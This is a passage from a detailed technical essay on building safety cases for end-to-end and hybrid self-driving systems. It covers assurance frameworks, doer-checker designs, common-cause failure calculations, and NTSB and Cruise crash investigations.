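The safety case for SimLingo adds "safe events" to this procedure, meaning the correct outcomes when an instruction is harmless. Without them, a car that refused every instruction would satisfy the argument about danger. One of the five functions is processing camera information properly, so even this safety case does not rest entirely on outward behaviour.

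Next, the developer needs evidence that the vehicle meets the requirements across a wide enough range of situations. Elluswamy calls evaluation the hardest part of the work. A network can predict recorded human driving accurately and still drive badly, because when it controls a real car, its small errors change the inputs it receives next. Randomly chosen recordings are mostly uneventful motorway driving, so Tesla assembles a test set with more difficult cases.

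Tesla also replays old failures in a learned simulator, a second network that generates the next camera images from past images and the car's actions. In one case, an earlier version of the software passed close to a pedestrian walking a dog at night, and the human driver intervened. In the replay, the newer version leaves more room. Engineers can also alter a recording, for instance by making a neighbouring car cut in.

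Such a replay supports a claim about that situation if the simulator is realistic enough. But Tesla can train the simulator on the same data as the driving network, so both may be weakest in the same rare situations. A driving network that mishandles black ice because it was trained on too little of it could then pass a test in which the simulated ice behaves like wet tarmac. Even with a perfect simulator, Tesla would need to show how many replays or miles are enough.

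The training and test data also become evidence. Wayve and the University of Warwick have developed a method for assessing them called OASISS, described in *Driving AI with the first quantifiable safety framework* (University of Warwick, 2025). The assessor first checks whether the data cover both the ODD and the conditions the vehicle may meet outside it. For example, the data for a car that will operate in London need to include snowy scenarios even if the car is not meant to drive in snow, because it sometimes snows there. The assessor then checks whether the data reflect how often conditions occur, such as the pattern of rainfall. Data that matched London's weather exactly would contain very little snow, so the assessor has to find gaps in the first check that the second would allow. If the data do not meet a requirement, the developer can explain why the car is still safe.

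Monitoring continues after release because new situations keep appearing and each update can change any part of the car's driving behaviour. Nebot and Berrio Perez describe how developers can replay fleet recordings through a candidate update and score its proposed paths for safety and comfort before it controls a car. Experience on the road then adds evidence to the safety case or reveals defeaters.

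Tesla already cites such experience. Elluswamy said in 2026 that, over more than 10 billion miles, driving with Full Self-Driving was twice as safe as driving a Tesla manually with its active safety features on. Most owners use that software under supervision, so the figure largely measures how safely a person and a network drive together. It is much weaker evidence of how the network would drive if nobody were ready to take over. Guan and colleagues find that public evidence for end-to-end driving consists mostly of benchmark results, and that formal verification is far less developed.

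### Assurance 2.0

The most detailed public attempt to structure a safety case for an end-to-end car comes from Warwick, with a co-author from Wayve. Chen, Elizebeth and colleagues (2025), in *A Scalable Framework for Safety Assurance of Self-Driving Vehicles*, apply their template to AV2.0, Wayve's driving system. They build on Assurance 2.0, a method by Robin Bloomfield and John Rushby that allows five kinds of step between claims. Here they are with invented examples from the warehouse:

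| Argument block | What the author does | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Concretion | Makes a vague claim specific | "Safe around people" becomes "at most one strike in a million encounters" |
| Substitution | Replaces a claim with an equivalent or more useful one | "The robot stops in time" becomes "the simulated robot stops in time" |
| Decomposition | Splits a claim into smaller ones | Separate claims cover people standing, kneeling and pushing trolleys |
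| Calculation | Derives a claim from numbers | Speed, delay and deceleration give a stopping distance of 1.2 metres |
| Evidence incorporation | Connects a claim to evidence | A log of braking trials supports the assumed deceleration |

A side claim justifies a step in the argument. The substitution in the table needs the side claim that the simulator predicts how the real robot brakes. A defeater might be that the simulated robot carries no load, while the real one often carries a full bin. The safety case's author has to answer the defeater or explicitly accept it as a remaining risk. Bloomfield and Rushby want developers to look for defeaters, and to stop only when no credible new information would overturn the conclusion.

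Chen and colleagues begin with the claim that the vehicle is acceptably safe. They replace this with the claim that the vehicle meets all its requirements, with the side claim that the requirements are complete and correct. They then divide the argument into three tiers.

The first tier has three development phases: requirements engineering, verification and validation, and post-deployment. The second tier divides these into five, six and four life-cycle steps respectively. The verification and validation steps run from analysing what needs testing, through planning and designing the tests, to running them and closing the test cycle.

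The third tier breaks each step down by six factors borrowed from manufacturing quality control. "Man" means the people who do the work, "Machine" their tools, and "Method" their procedures. "Material" covers what goes into and comes out of the work, including data sets, requirements and test results. "Environment" mainly means the organisation and its policies. "Measurement" is the check on the other five, so each step has five claims about the work and five about how well somebody checked it. With fifteen steps, the complete argument has at least 150 subcases.

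The argument is divided entirely by process, so none of these subcases is about a component such as a camera, a planner or a brake. "Machine" and "Environment" do not refer to the car and the road. The phase in which engineers build the components has no separate branch, because the authors treat it as part of requirements engineering. This structure suits a single network because whoever writes the safety case never has to divide the network into parts.

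### The evidence in Wayve's case study

The full template has fifteen worksheets, one for each of the first five factors in each phase. The published case study presents three of them.

The first covers the Material of requirements engineering. Its evidence includes documents that define the ODD, the vehicle's behaviour and the customer's needs. An initial review report supports the claim that the ODD requirements are complete and correct, and a stakeholder satisfaction report supports the customer requirements. Later rows add a requirements validation report, an OASISS score for the data, and change logs and version histories that have passed an audit.

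The second worksheet covers the people working on verification and validation. Somebody checks each person's CV for evidence that they are suitably qualified and experienced for their role. A test manager, for example, needs a relevant degree, experience of validating machine-learning models, and an understanding of end-to-end architectures.

The third covers the methods used after deployment. Wayve documents techniques for logging data, learning from the whole fleet, analysing incidents and retesting the vehicle after a change. Audit reports show whether these techniques comply with ISO/TS 5083 on the safety of automated driving and ISO 21434 on cybersecurity.

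The three worksheets contain no driving results, such as collision rates, passing distances or the outcomes of simulated scenarios. The template has a place for them under the Material of test execution, but the published case study does not include that worksheet. The worksheets also have no column for defeaters, one of the main additions in Assurance 2.0. The case study shows how Wayve might organise its evidence, but gives no basis for judging how safely AV2.0 drives.

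Chen and colleagues acknowledge one of these limits. They consider their qualitative measures of confidence insufficient for complex evidence and leave better ones to future work. A review report may come from two hours' reading or two months' analysis, and the template has no agreed way to give the longer analysis more weight.

### The warehouse robot's 150 subcases

For the warehouse robot controlled by a single VLA, the top claim would be that the robot is acceptably safe in this building. The author would substitute the claim that the robot meets all its requirements. These might include stopping before it touches anyone who comes into view at least 4.5 metres ahead, passing blind gaps at no more than 0.85 metres per second, and refusing any instruction that would swing its arm into someone.

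Under test execution, the people are the engineers who run the braking trials, and their tools include a dummy on a motorised sled. The method is the trial procedure, the material is the log of every trial, and the organisational factor might be a rule that lets the test lead block a release. Each has its own check, such as a calibration record for the sled. If the robot brakes late in a trial, an engineer can use this tree to find out whether the trial was sound, but not which part of the robot caused the late braking.

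The shortage of kneeling people in the training data belongs under the Material of requirements analysis. An OASISS-style assessment should reveal the gap if the ODD description lists postures, but the robot's ODD mentions only trained adults working on foot. Data with hardly any kneeling people could satisfy that description, and test designers working from it might never include a kneeling dummy.

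Ryan and McDermid (2024) point out in *Will the real Operating Domain please stand up?* that such descriptions rest on human understanding of how conditions vary, and that developers use them to shape data collection, testing and deployment. One omission can therefore weaken several branches of the safety case at once, even though the branches would appear to support each other.

### Good process, bad robot

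Even if qualified engineers followed audited procedures and reviewers approved the requirements, the VLA may still have learned to recognise people by their upright outline. It could then drive into somebody kneeling at a low shelf. A behavioural safety case therefore needs both performance assurance and process assurance, which an earlier University of Warwick report, *Cross-Domain Safety Assurance for Automated Transport Systems* (2023), treats under separate headings.

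Process evidence still matters because it affects how far a reader should trust the results. A log of 10,000 successful braking trials is weak evidence if nobody calibrated the sled, or if the engineers repeated failed trials without reporting the failures. But a safety case must also include the results, because process evidence shows only how reliable the measurements are.

With good results included, most of the remaining weight falls on the side claim that the requirements are complete. The author can make them complete by making them very broad, for instance by requiring that the robot never strike anyone. The gap then moves to the trials, which cover only the situations that somebody listed. The chance of a strike in a given encounter is

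P(strike) = P(listed) × P(strike, given listed) + P(unlisted) × P(strike, given unlisted)

The robot's target is at most one strike in a million encounters. Suppose the trials show that the first term is negligible. If one encounter in 100 is of a kind nobody listed, and the robot strikes the person in one of every 1,000 of those, the second term is 1 in 100,000, which is ten times the target, and more trials of the listed situations would not change it.

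Tesla's and Wayve's arguments about generalisation concern the last factor. If a learned driver handles unfamiliar situations better than a set of rules does, the list can be less complete. In the example, a robot that struck someone in one of every 10,000 unlisted encounters would just meet the target.

To support this with evidence, a developer could keep some kinds of situation out of the training data and test the robot on them. The developers of SMIRK, a simulated emergency-braking system, did something similar with its pedestrian detector, reserving the child and the road worker for the final verification. Developers can only hold back situations they have thought of, so success on such tests is indirect evidence about the rest, but it does bear on how the robot handles unfamiliar situations. A demonstration drive in a new city is weaker evidence of the same kind, because most of what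 happens there is familiar.

### Modular safety cases need the same claim

Supporters of end-to-end policies can reply that a modular safety case also depends on complete requirements for the whole robot. SMIRK's requirements, for example, left out people lying in the road. A modular case also needs contracts between modules that pass on everything that matters. The map of free space outside the school did not pass on everything that mattered.

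This reply is right about the top level of the safety argument, where a modular stack provides no better way to know that the list of hazards is complete. At lower levels, though, good interfaces can reduce the number of combinations the evidence has to cover.

Suppose testers of the warehouse robot want to vary six postures, five kinds of lighting, ten directions of approach and eight arm positions. For the single policy, any of these could affect any part of the robot's behaviour, so there are 6 × 5 × 10 × 8 = 2,400 combinations. In the modular robot, the planner receives the person's position but not their posture. If posture and lighting affect only the detector, and approach and arm position affect only the planner, the testers need 30 combinations for the detector and 80 for the planner, or 110 in total.

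This saving depends on the interface separating the factors that cleanly. If the raised arm blocks the camera, arm position also affects the detector, and the detector's 30 combinations become 240. The testers also need some trials of the whole robot to find unexpected connections. Even so, a developer of a single policy needs another reason to test fewer than 2,400 combinations, such as evidence that the network responds to many of them in the same way.

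The Warwick framework cannot show which design is safer, because an author could use the same 150 subcases for either. Chen and colleagues suggest adapting them to aircraft as well. Siddartha Khastgir, a co-author of the paper, expects end-to-end systems to be faster to develop, but said in a Reuters report carried by Claims Journal, "I wouldn't say that one technology is safer than the other." Nissan plans to use Wayve's system in a van in Japan but is still assessing its safety. Nissan's technology chief, Eiichi Akashi, calls the system the "most advanced" but has difficulty seeing how it makes decisions.

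Kendall argues that engineers will not be able to trace each outcome to a single line of code in any complex intelligent machine, but that other tools can now tell them a good deal about a network. Kendall also warns that combining learned driving with a rule-based stack can produce "the worst of both worlds". Yet Understanding AI's *Waymo and Tesla’s self-driving systems are more similar than people think* notes that Wayve's own architecture diagram includes a "safety expert sub-system", about which the company has published little. If that subsystem can catch the main network's mistakes, the safety case does not have to rest on the behaviour of one network alone.

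## The case for a learned driver with an independent checker

Waymo, General Motors (GM), NVIDIA and Mobileye each build some version of a hybrid design in which a separate checker can veto the learned driver's plans, and they have described their designs in more detail than Wayve has. Supporters want the driving skill of an end-to-end policy, with a safety case that rests mostly on a checker that is smaller and easier to examine. The public accounts of these designs come from the companies that sell them and don't include how often the checker steps in or how many dangerous plans it misses.

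### What the four companies build

The robotaxi company Waymo described the design of its driving system in *Demonstrably Safe AI For Autonomous Driving* in December 2025. One part of its model combines camera, lidar and radar data. Another, a vision-language model, interprets unusual scenes. Both feed a decoder that forecasts what other road users will do and generates paths for the car. Waymo trains these parts together, end to end, and they exchange learned numerical representations. The model also outputs objects and road layout in readable form. A "separate and rigorous onboard validation layer" checks each path the model produces.

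Waymo gave its reasons in August 2026 in *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles*. The company said its early collection of specialised modules had become "modular spaghetti" that was impossible to maintain at scale, but that people struggle to understand the decisions of a pure end-to-end network. Srikanth Thirumalai, Waymo's vice president of onboard software, said in Axios' *Waymo says there's no AI shortcut to self-driving* that pure end-to-end systems "are not able to meet our safety bar". Thirumalai gave no test results to support this, and Axios notes that the standards Waymo wants the industry to adopt would favour Waymo.

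GM calls its version compound AI. In *Compound AI*, Agarwal (2026) describes shared encoders that turn sensor data into an internal representation, and decoders that turn this into a readable map and a list of moving objects. The path generator uses both. Guardrails then check the path against physics, drivable space and safety margins. Agarwal, GM's director of onboard autonomy, argues that guardrails around a pure end-to-end network would not be enough because engineers still could not inspect how it reached its plan. Readable outputs let them test perception separately and trace some failures. Agarwal presents the design as GM's answer to "99% of everyday autonomous driving" and leaves to other research the rarest situations, which are the hardest part of a safety case.

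NVIDIA, which sells chips and driving software to carmakers, runs two complete driving systems side by side. According to Nikkei Business' *E2E自動運転サミット2026 イベントリポート* (2026), a sponsored report on an industry summit in Japan, a classical stack and a reasoning stack each generate a path, and an arbitration layer compares the paths in real time and chooses one. The reasoning stack uses Alpamayo, NVIDIA's family of vision-language-action models. TechInformed (2026) reported that Jensen Huang, NVIDIA's chief executive, told an audience in January that when confidence is low, a "policy and safety evaluator" switches to "a simpler, safer guardrail system". NVIDIA describes its guardrails as deterministic and rule-based.

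Mobileye, which supplies driver-assistance systems, also uses the name compound AI, but it does not train its main system end to end. Its technology chief and chief executive, Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua (2023), argued in *Are we on the edge of a “ChatGPT moment” for autonomous driving?* that end-to-end learning is "neither necessary nor sufficient" for self-driving. They wanted regulators to have a say in trade-offs, such as how fast to pass parked cars that might hide a child. They also wanted engineers to be able to fix a repeatable mistake without making the rest of the driving worse. Finally, they objected that a single network would fail too often, citing a demonstration in which Tesla's software ran for about an hour between failures. That 2023 demonstration is weak evidence about current networks, but the objections about regulation and repair do not depend on it.

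Mobileye instead trains a separate system for each type of sensor and combines their results afterwards. Shashua and Shalev-Schwartz defend this in *Navigating The Path to Autonomous Mobility* with a simplified mathematical model in which radar and lidar are easy to learn from and the camera is hard. When one network trains on all three, the easy sensors already give the right answer in nearly every example, so the network learns little from the camera. In this model, if each sensor errs once in 1,000 cases, the joint network needs roughly 1,000 times as long to benefit from the camera as a network trained on the camera alone. Real training may behave differently. Mobileye keeps an end-to-end output only as an additional, less reliable backup.

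### Letting the checker carry the safety claim

Engineers call the general idea the doer-checker pattern. The doer is the learned driver, and the safety argument runs as follows:

1. The learned driver is too complex for anyone to show directly that it almost never produces a dangerous plan.
2. It is easier to recognise a dangerous plan than to produce a good one, so the checker can be a small program with a clear specification.
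3. Every plan goes through the checker, and the learned driver cannot overrule it.
4. If the checker rejects a plan, a fallback takes over and brings the vehicle to a safe state.
5. A dangerous plan therefore causes harm only if the checker or the fallback fails. Those two need the strictest assurance, and the learned driver needs only ordinary assurance.

Designers can easily undermine the rule that the network must not overrule the checker. Suppose the checker keeps stopping a car at the entrance to a narrow alley, so designers let the network override it by signaling that the alley is wide enough. A fault in the network can now switch off the protection, so the network is once again as safety-critical as the checker.

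In cars, the last step of the argument corresponds to splitting integrity levels. *Safety Analysis for Vehicle Guidance Systems with Dynamic Fault Trees* (2019) describes one such design. A nominal path includes all the comfort functions and needs only ordinary quality management (QM). A reduced safety path, with its own simpler perception and planning, meets ASIL D.

*Safety Integrity Framework for Automated Driving* (Werling, Faller and colleagues, 2025) gives an even simpler example. If a lane-keeping system suddenly steers with extreme force, no human driver can hold the car, so preventing this requires ASIL D. A limiter on the steering force is enough to do that without cameras. The driver can correct gentler mistakes, so the complicated software that finds the lane usually needs only QM.

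The limiter can be simple because a person handles everything else. When nobody is watching the road, the checker has to recognise that a plan leads into a stationary lorry, so it needs its own perception, which can make errors. Werling and colleagues address this problem in the framework behind BMW's Personal Pilot L3, which drives in motorway traffic jams at up to 60 km/h while the driver looks away. In a simplified version of the design, a comfort channel does the ordinary driving. Three simple safety channels, using camera, radar and lidar respectively, each check the distance to obstacles, and the car brakes hard if two of them request it. Safety therefore does not depend on the comfort channel, which is the intended benefit of a doer-checker design.

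The three safety channels, however, must keep the full integrity level. ISO 26262 lets engineers lower the level of redundant parts only if each part could meet the original requirement alone, and a channel that occasionally misses a vehicle could not. Werling and colleagues regard this as a limitation of the standard. In practice, the rule makes imperfect checkers expensive to build, even when there are several of them.

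The warehouse robot could use the same pattern. Its VLA would propose a movement for the next two seconds, and a short program connected to a laser scanner would veto any movement that did not leave room to stop before reaching a person. The safety case would need claims that the scanner detects people, that the program calculates stopping distance correctly, that the brakes work, and that no command reaches the motors without passing the check. The program would also need a rule for slowing at blind gaps. The checker would not stop the robot from dropping a bin on somebody's foot, so the safety case would still need strong evidence about the VLA itself for that hazard.

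### One in ten million, if the failures are independent

Suppose the learned driver proposes a dangerous plan once in 10,000 encounters with a person, and the checker misses 1 dangerous plan in 1,000. If the two failures are independent, a dangerous plan gets through once in 10 million encounters (10,000 × 1,000), a far lower failure rate than either part has to achieve alone.

Now suppose that 5% of the driver's dangerous plans have a cause that also defeats the checker, such as low sun or an unfamiliar kind of obstacle. This is a common-cause failure. In a million encounters, the driver produces 100 dangerous plans. The five with the shared cause all get past the checker, as do an average of about 0.1 of the other 95. The total is about 5.1 in a million, roughly 50 times the rate if the failures were independent.

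In general, if *p* is the driver's failure rate, *m* the checker's miss rate when there is no shared cause, and *s* the share of the driver's failures with a shared cause, then

P(dangerous plan gets through) = *p* × [*s* + (1 − *s*) × *m*]

The table uses the same driver throughout and shows how many dangerous plans get through in 10 million encounters.

| Share of driver failures with a shared cause | Checker misses 1 in 1,000 | Checker misses 1 in 10,000 |
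|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 0.1 |
| 0.1% | 2 | 1.1 |
| 1% | 11 | 10 |
| 5% | 51 | 50 |

A checker that is ten times better makes almost no difference once 5% of the failures have a shared cause. The warehouse robot's target of at most one strike in a million encounters allows 10 strikes in this table. If even 1% of the failures had a shared cause, they would use up all 10. The 5% is invented, and the companies' accounts do not provide a real figure.

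Companies that publish their mathematics acknowledge that they rely on independent failures. In Mobileye's Primary-Guardian-Fallback scheme, the primary system makes an estimate, such as the lane's position. The guardian checks whether the estimate is valid, and the fallback supplies another if it is not. The combination can go wrong only if at least two of the three fail. If each fails with probability ε and the failures are independent, each of the three possible pairs fails with probability ε², so the total is at most 3ε². If ε is 1 in 1,000, this bound is 3 in a million. Shashua and Shalev-Shwartz state independence as a condition of their theorem, but the theorem does not show that real sensors satisfy it.

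Werling and colleagues work through a similar case with their three voting channels. In 1,000 encounters with a pedestrian, the sensors miss the pedestrian zero, one and two times respectively. If these misses are independent, the estimated chance that two or more sensors miss the same pedestrian is about 1 in 90,000. Testing the complete system without using its structure would take around 100,000 successful stops to support the same estimate, so assuming independence reduces the data needed by a factor of 100. They warn that rain both shortens the distance at which sensors detect obstacles and makes the road slippery. Late detections and long braking distances therefore tend to occur together, and a calculation that treats them as independent will underestimate the risk.

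Engineers save no testing if they measure the overlap by running the vehicle and counting how many dangerous plans the checker stops. To meet the warehouse target, the checker has to stop at least 99% of the dangerous plans that the VLA actually produces. Engineers could be about 95% confident of this after the checker had stopped 300 out of 300. The VLA would need 3 million encounters to produce 300 dangerous plans, and 3 million encounters without a strike would support the target directly, with no argument about the checker. Engineers save testing only if they create dangerous plans on purpose, usually in simulation. They then have to show that the invented failures resemble the real ones, including the shared causes.

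### When the checker relies on the driver's perception

The easiest way to create a shared cause of failure is to give the checker the learned driver's own list of objects. GM's design allows this, since Agarwal writes that the guardrails can use maps and tracked objects from the perception decoders, which work from the same encoders as the path generator. If the encoders miss a kneeling man, the driver and the checker may both miss him.

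Waymo's position is less clear. It calls the validation layer independent, but its December post also says the decoder that generates the car's path produces "signals for trajectory validation", and presents the model's readable objects as a basis for safety checks in the car. The layer may also have other sources of information. To justify calling the layer independent in a safety case, Waymo would have to show which inputs the layer and the model share and what happens when a shared input is wrong.

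A checker that shares the driver's perception can still reject a path that runs into an object on the list or takes a bend faster than the tyres allow. It protects against bad planning but gives little protection against bad perception. The shared-cause figure for this design is therefore at least the proportion of dangerous plans that begin with an error in the shared perception. For a network facing unfamiliar scenes, that proportion could be far more than 5%.

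*The Safety Shell* (2023) compared several arrangements of a main driving channel and its backups in simulation. In a two-channel design, collisions increased when a fault affected both channels' world models, although the design still avoided them in some scenarios. Adding a third channel clearly helped, even though that channel had limited abilities.

Mobileye's main selling point is separation. Its *True Redundancy* describes separate sensors feeding separate models of the surroundings, and Shashua wrote in a 2018 Mobileye post that fusing the sensors is "good for comfort of driving but is bad for safety". Fusion usually gives the best single estimate, so a sensible compromise is to let the learned driver use fused data and give the checker its own sensors. BMW does roughly this. Separate sensors remove some shared causes of failure, but others remain, including bad weather and missing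 requirements. For example, if the camera and lidar teams both assume that people stand upright, both systems may mishandle somebody lying in the road.

### A checker that is itself learned

The doer-checker argument depends on the checker being simple enough to verify. Waymo's August post describes its validation layer as an "AI-based safety system" that checks plans against physical limits and traffic law, using techniques such as reinforcement learning and reasoning inspired by generative AI.

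Some of those checks, such as the one on stopping distance, need no learning. Traffic law is harder, because whether a car may cross a solid line to get round a broken-down bus depends on the circumstances. A rigid rule would leave the car stuck behind the bus, whereas a learned checker could allow the exception. This is a good reason to use learning, but the safety case then contains two networks. People can't place the same confidence in a learned checker as in a short program, so the checker needs its own evidence about data, requirements and performance.

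A learned checker may also have the same gaps in its training as the driver it checks. Waymo derives its driver, its simulator and the "Critic" that evaluates its driving from one foundation model, and does not say whether the validation layer also comes from that model. If it does, a kind of obstacle missing from the original training data could cause errors in the plan, the check and the simulated tests at the same time. One solution is to put a small set of fixed limits behind the learned checker and base the strictest safety claims on those limits alone.

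NVIDIA's rule-based guardrails avoid this difficulty, but the arbitration layer has to switch to them at the right time. Huang describes the car falling back when confidence is low, but a network can misread a scene with high confidence. A diagram published by NVIDIA (2025) also includes anomaly signals and a set of guardrails, which suggests that the choice does not depend on the network's confidence alone. Either way, safety depends on the arbitration layer, because a better path only helps if the layer picks it.

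### A better driver can make the checker worse

Even a simple checker with its own sensors does not have a fixed miss rate. The share of dangerous plans it catches depends on what kinds the driver produces, and training changes the mix. Terrosi, Strigini and Bondavalli (2022), in *Impact of Machine Learning on Safety Monitors*, describe the usual plan, which is to measure the checker's miss rate once, multiply it by the driver's failure rate, and keep using the result each time the driver improves. They call this "illusory".

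Suppose an early version of the driver produces 100 dangerous plans in a million encounters, and the checker catches 95 of them and misses five. After more training, the driver produces only 20, but eight are of the kind the checker misses. The driver on its own is now five times safer, but the checker's success rate has fallen from 95% to 60%, and the complete vehicle has eight crashes per million encounters instead of five.

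Terrosi and colleagues looked for this effect in a driving simulator. They saved an end-to-end driving network at several stages of its training, recorded the crashes each version caused, and replayed them with a lidar-based monitor that could brake in the last two seconds. Some improvements to the network did make the monitor less effective, and they report that more training can make the network's own driving safer but the vehicle as a whole less safe. The networks were immature and the vehicle primitive, so the experiment shows that the effect can happen, but not how common it is in commercial cars. Because it can happen, a developer who retrains the driver has to test the driver and checker together again. This removes one of the pattern's main attractions, that engineers could assess the checker once and then update the driver freely.

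### When stopping is the hazard

A checker can also reject safe plans. If it does so once in 1,000 encounters, then in a million encounters it will stop about 100 dangerous plans and about 1,000 safe ones. If one in 1,000 of those needless stops causes a following vehicle to hit the car, the checker causes one collision per million encounters. That is ten times the rate at which dangerous plans get through in the independent calculation.

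Werling and colleagues treat unnecessary hard braking as a hazard with its own requirement and integrity level. The checker then has to reliably avoid both missed and needless braking, which makes it harder to keep simple. If the car brakes whenever any one of three sensors requests it, needless braking becomes three times as likely, according to Driving Vision News' *Mobileye CEO Presentation “Now. Next. Beyond”* (2025). Requiring two of the three to agree reduces both misses and false alarms, again provided their errors are independent.

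Rules that demand a fixed safety margin can also be inflexible. *The Safety Shell* simulated a checker based on Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS), Mobileye's formulas for safe distances and responses. The checker braked at 8 m/s², close to the limit of a car's tyres on a dry road. When an object stayed in front of the car, the RSS design could not continue the journey.

Public figures for how often a checker intervenes are old. In tests described in *SafetyNet* (2021), a fallback layer controlled a car in downtown San Francisco for about 7.9% of the driving time. The learned planner had trained on only 300 hours of driving, so current systems should need far less help. But a fallback that drives 7.9% of the time needs a safety case for its own driving. The fallback layer also missed a few of the planner's failures, mostly because it set no limit on how close the car could come to the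 edge of its lane and did not fully allow for uncertainty about what other road users would do.

The safety case must also cover what happens after the checker rejects a plan. *Better Safe Than Sorry* (2024) describes a sequence of fallbacks for a simulated car. If the new plan fails its check, the car continues with the previous one, as long as it is still safe. Otherwise the car follows a fail-safe path worked out in advance. The last resort is an emergency stop, which bypasses the checker because no alternative remains. The safety case therefore needs a separate argument that stopping is acceptable wherever it might happen, including on a railway crossing or just after a blind bend.

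Stopping is a much better fallback for the warehouse robot than for a car on a motorway, because the robot comes to rest within 1.2 metres and has no fast traffic behind it. A hard stop might still throw a bin off the arm, but the designers can limit that risk with a better gripper. The pattern gives the strongest safety case to machines that can stop almost anywhere without creating a new danger.

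### The interface comes back

Supporters of end-to-end learning object that the checker restores the hand-made interface they wanted to remove. It needs much the same list of objects that Tesla stopped passing to a planner. In Elluswamy's example of a puddle across the lane, the checker would block the sensible move into the oncoming lane unless it could judge when to allow it, and Tesla found much the same judgement very hard to program. Kendall's warning about "the worst of both worlds" applies if the checker often overrules a driver that has interpreted the scene more accurately.

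Waymo and GM can reply that their checkers don't choose the manoeuvre. The learned driver still receives the full internal representation, and the checker only has to decide whether the car could avoid everything nearby if it followed the plan. At the puddle, the checker would need the positions and speeds of oncoming vehicles and the length of road that is visibly clear, but it would not have to decide whether driving round the water is worthwhile. Readable outputs also give engineers something to examine. In Yoshida's *Has Waymo Gone End-to-End AI?*, Phil Koopman, an autonomous-vehicle safety specialist at Carnegie Mellon University, argues that end-to-end systems need a middle layer where people can "wiretap" what is going on.

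This reply works for hazards that the checker can represent using position, speed and space. It fails for Tesla's example of the skidding car, because a checker that uses only position and velocity would at first approve a plan to carry on at full speed. The checker would let a learned driver that recognises the skid brake early, but it would not help one that misses the skid until the other car bounces back into the lane. Waymo's example of a vehicle on fire raises the same problem, because the lanes beside it may be physically clear and Waymo relies on its vision-language model to recognise that its own car should turn round or take another route. For hazards like these, the checker provides little support for the safety claim, so the learned driver needs stronger assurance than usual.

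## What reported failures of each design show

A crash can disprove a claim in a safety case if somebody finds out what the controller did. Two US agencies publish most of the useful files. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) investigates individual accidents and states a probable cause. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) looks for defects across whole fleets. It starts with a preliminary evaluation, can upgrade that to an engineering analysis, and can press for a recall if it finds a defect. An open investigation does not mean that NHTSA has found a defect. In a software recall, the company usually updates the cars remotely.

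### Uber's test car in Tempe

On the evening of March 18, 2018, a test car run by Uber's Advanced Technologies Group killed Elaine Herzberg, who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona, away from any crosswalk. The car was a Volvo fitted with Uber's driving system, and it carried a human operator who was supposed to take over in an emergency. The NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019) reconstructs the last ten seconds before the crash from the car's recorded data.

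Uber's system was a modular stack that detected and labelled each object, tracked it, predicted its path and adjusted the car's motion accordingly. The predicted path depended on the label. The system assumed that a vehicle or bicycle in a traffic lane would follow that lane, but it treated objects labelled "other" as stationary. Whenever an object's label changed, the system stopped using the object's earlier positions.

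| Seconds before impact | Label given to Herzberg | Predicted path |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | None |
| 5.2 | Other | Stationary |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Stationary |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the next lane |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Switches between vehicle and other | Switches between the last two |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Stationary |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the next lane |
| 1.5 | Other | Stationary, partly in the car's lane |
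| 1.2 | Bicycle | In the car's lane |

The system identified an emergency only after its last prediction. It then did not brake for one second, because Uber was worried about false alarms and had designed in a pause to give the system time to check the hazard and the operator time to take over. After the pause, the system could brake hard only if that would prevent the collision altogether. Hard braking would not have prevented it, so the system sounded an alert and began planning a gentle slowdown before the car hit Herzberg at 39 mph.

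A rough calculation from the recorded speeds shows that the delay caused by the wrong predictions mattered more than the one-second pause. When the system recognised the emergency, the car was about 22 metres from Herzberg. Uber's design capped both the braking force and how quickly it could build up, so braking at once would have cut the impact speed only to about 35 mph. At 2.6 seconds before impact, the car was about 50 metres away and could have stopped in about 42 metres within the same limits.

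In a safety case split by component, the claim that the sensors detect people in time would have been true, since the radar detected Herzberg from about 110 metres. The claims that the system predicted paths correctly and that the requirements covered everyone on the road would have been false. The NTSB found that the design did not consider pedestrians crossing away from a crosswalk. The system reported no sensor or system failures during the trip, so this was a functional insufficiency.

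The interface between the classifier and the tracker made the problem worse. A classifier can reasonably switch between labels for a person pushing a bicycle. The tracker could still have measured Herzberg's speed, but Uber had designed the system to ignore an object's tracking history whenever its label changed. A contract between the two modules would have had to cover label changes as well as wrong labels.

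The NTSB identified the probable cause as the operator's failure to watch the road while distracted by a mobile phone, not any of the above. It listed Uber's poor risk assessment and oversight of its operators among the contributing factors. It concluded that an attentive operator would probably have had time to avoid the crash or reduce its severity. Uber had also turned off the Volvo's own collision warning and emergency braking, which left the operator as the main safeguard.

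Uber changed the software to keep an object's history when its label changes, and to brake as hard as its limits allow even when it cannot prevent a collision. Uber also made the Volvo's own safety systems available during automated driving. According to Fortune (2019), Uber told the NTSB that the new software would have started braking more than four seconds before the impact. This company estimate covers a single scene, so it is little evidence of how the software would respond to other people who are hard to classify.

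### Cruise's robotaxi in San Francisco

On October 2, 2023, a human-driven car in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a driverless robotaxi run by Cruise, a GM subsidiary. The robotaxi braked, hit her and stopped. Then it tried to pull over, dragging her about 20 feet.

Cruise's driving software used separate perception, prediction and planning modules. After a collision, Cruise hired the engineering firm Exponent to find the technical cause and published the review in January 2024. Exponent found that the software had wrongly registered the collision as a side impact. The car then pulled out of traffic, which is a sensible response to a minor side impact but here caused a second injury.

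The false claim was about the fallback, for which a safety case might say that the car reaches a safe state after any collision. That depends on the car identifying what it hit and locating the person just after the impact, when the person may be too close for the sensors to detect properly. In November 2023, Cruise recalled 950 cars and changed their software so that they would stay stopped after a collision like this one.

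Koopman (2025) argues in *What's Missing From Computer-Based System Safety?* that a safety case should limit patterns of harm as well as total risk. A fleet could meet a target for injuries per million miles even if most of the injuries fell on people in one neighbourhood. Koopman's example is the Tenderloin, a poor district of San Francisco. The dragging and a Cruise collision with a fire engine both happened at its edge, and 11 of the 74 robotaxi incidents recorded by the city's fire department were in the district. Eleven incidents are too few to establish such a pattern without knowing how much the robotaxis drove there.

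### Waymo's recalls

During the years its recalls cover, Waymo moved from specialised modules to the hybrid design it described in December 2025. The defect descriptions in those recalls identify the faulty behaviour but not the part of the software that caused it, so they are weak evidence about either design.

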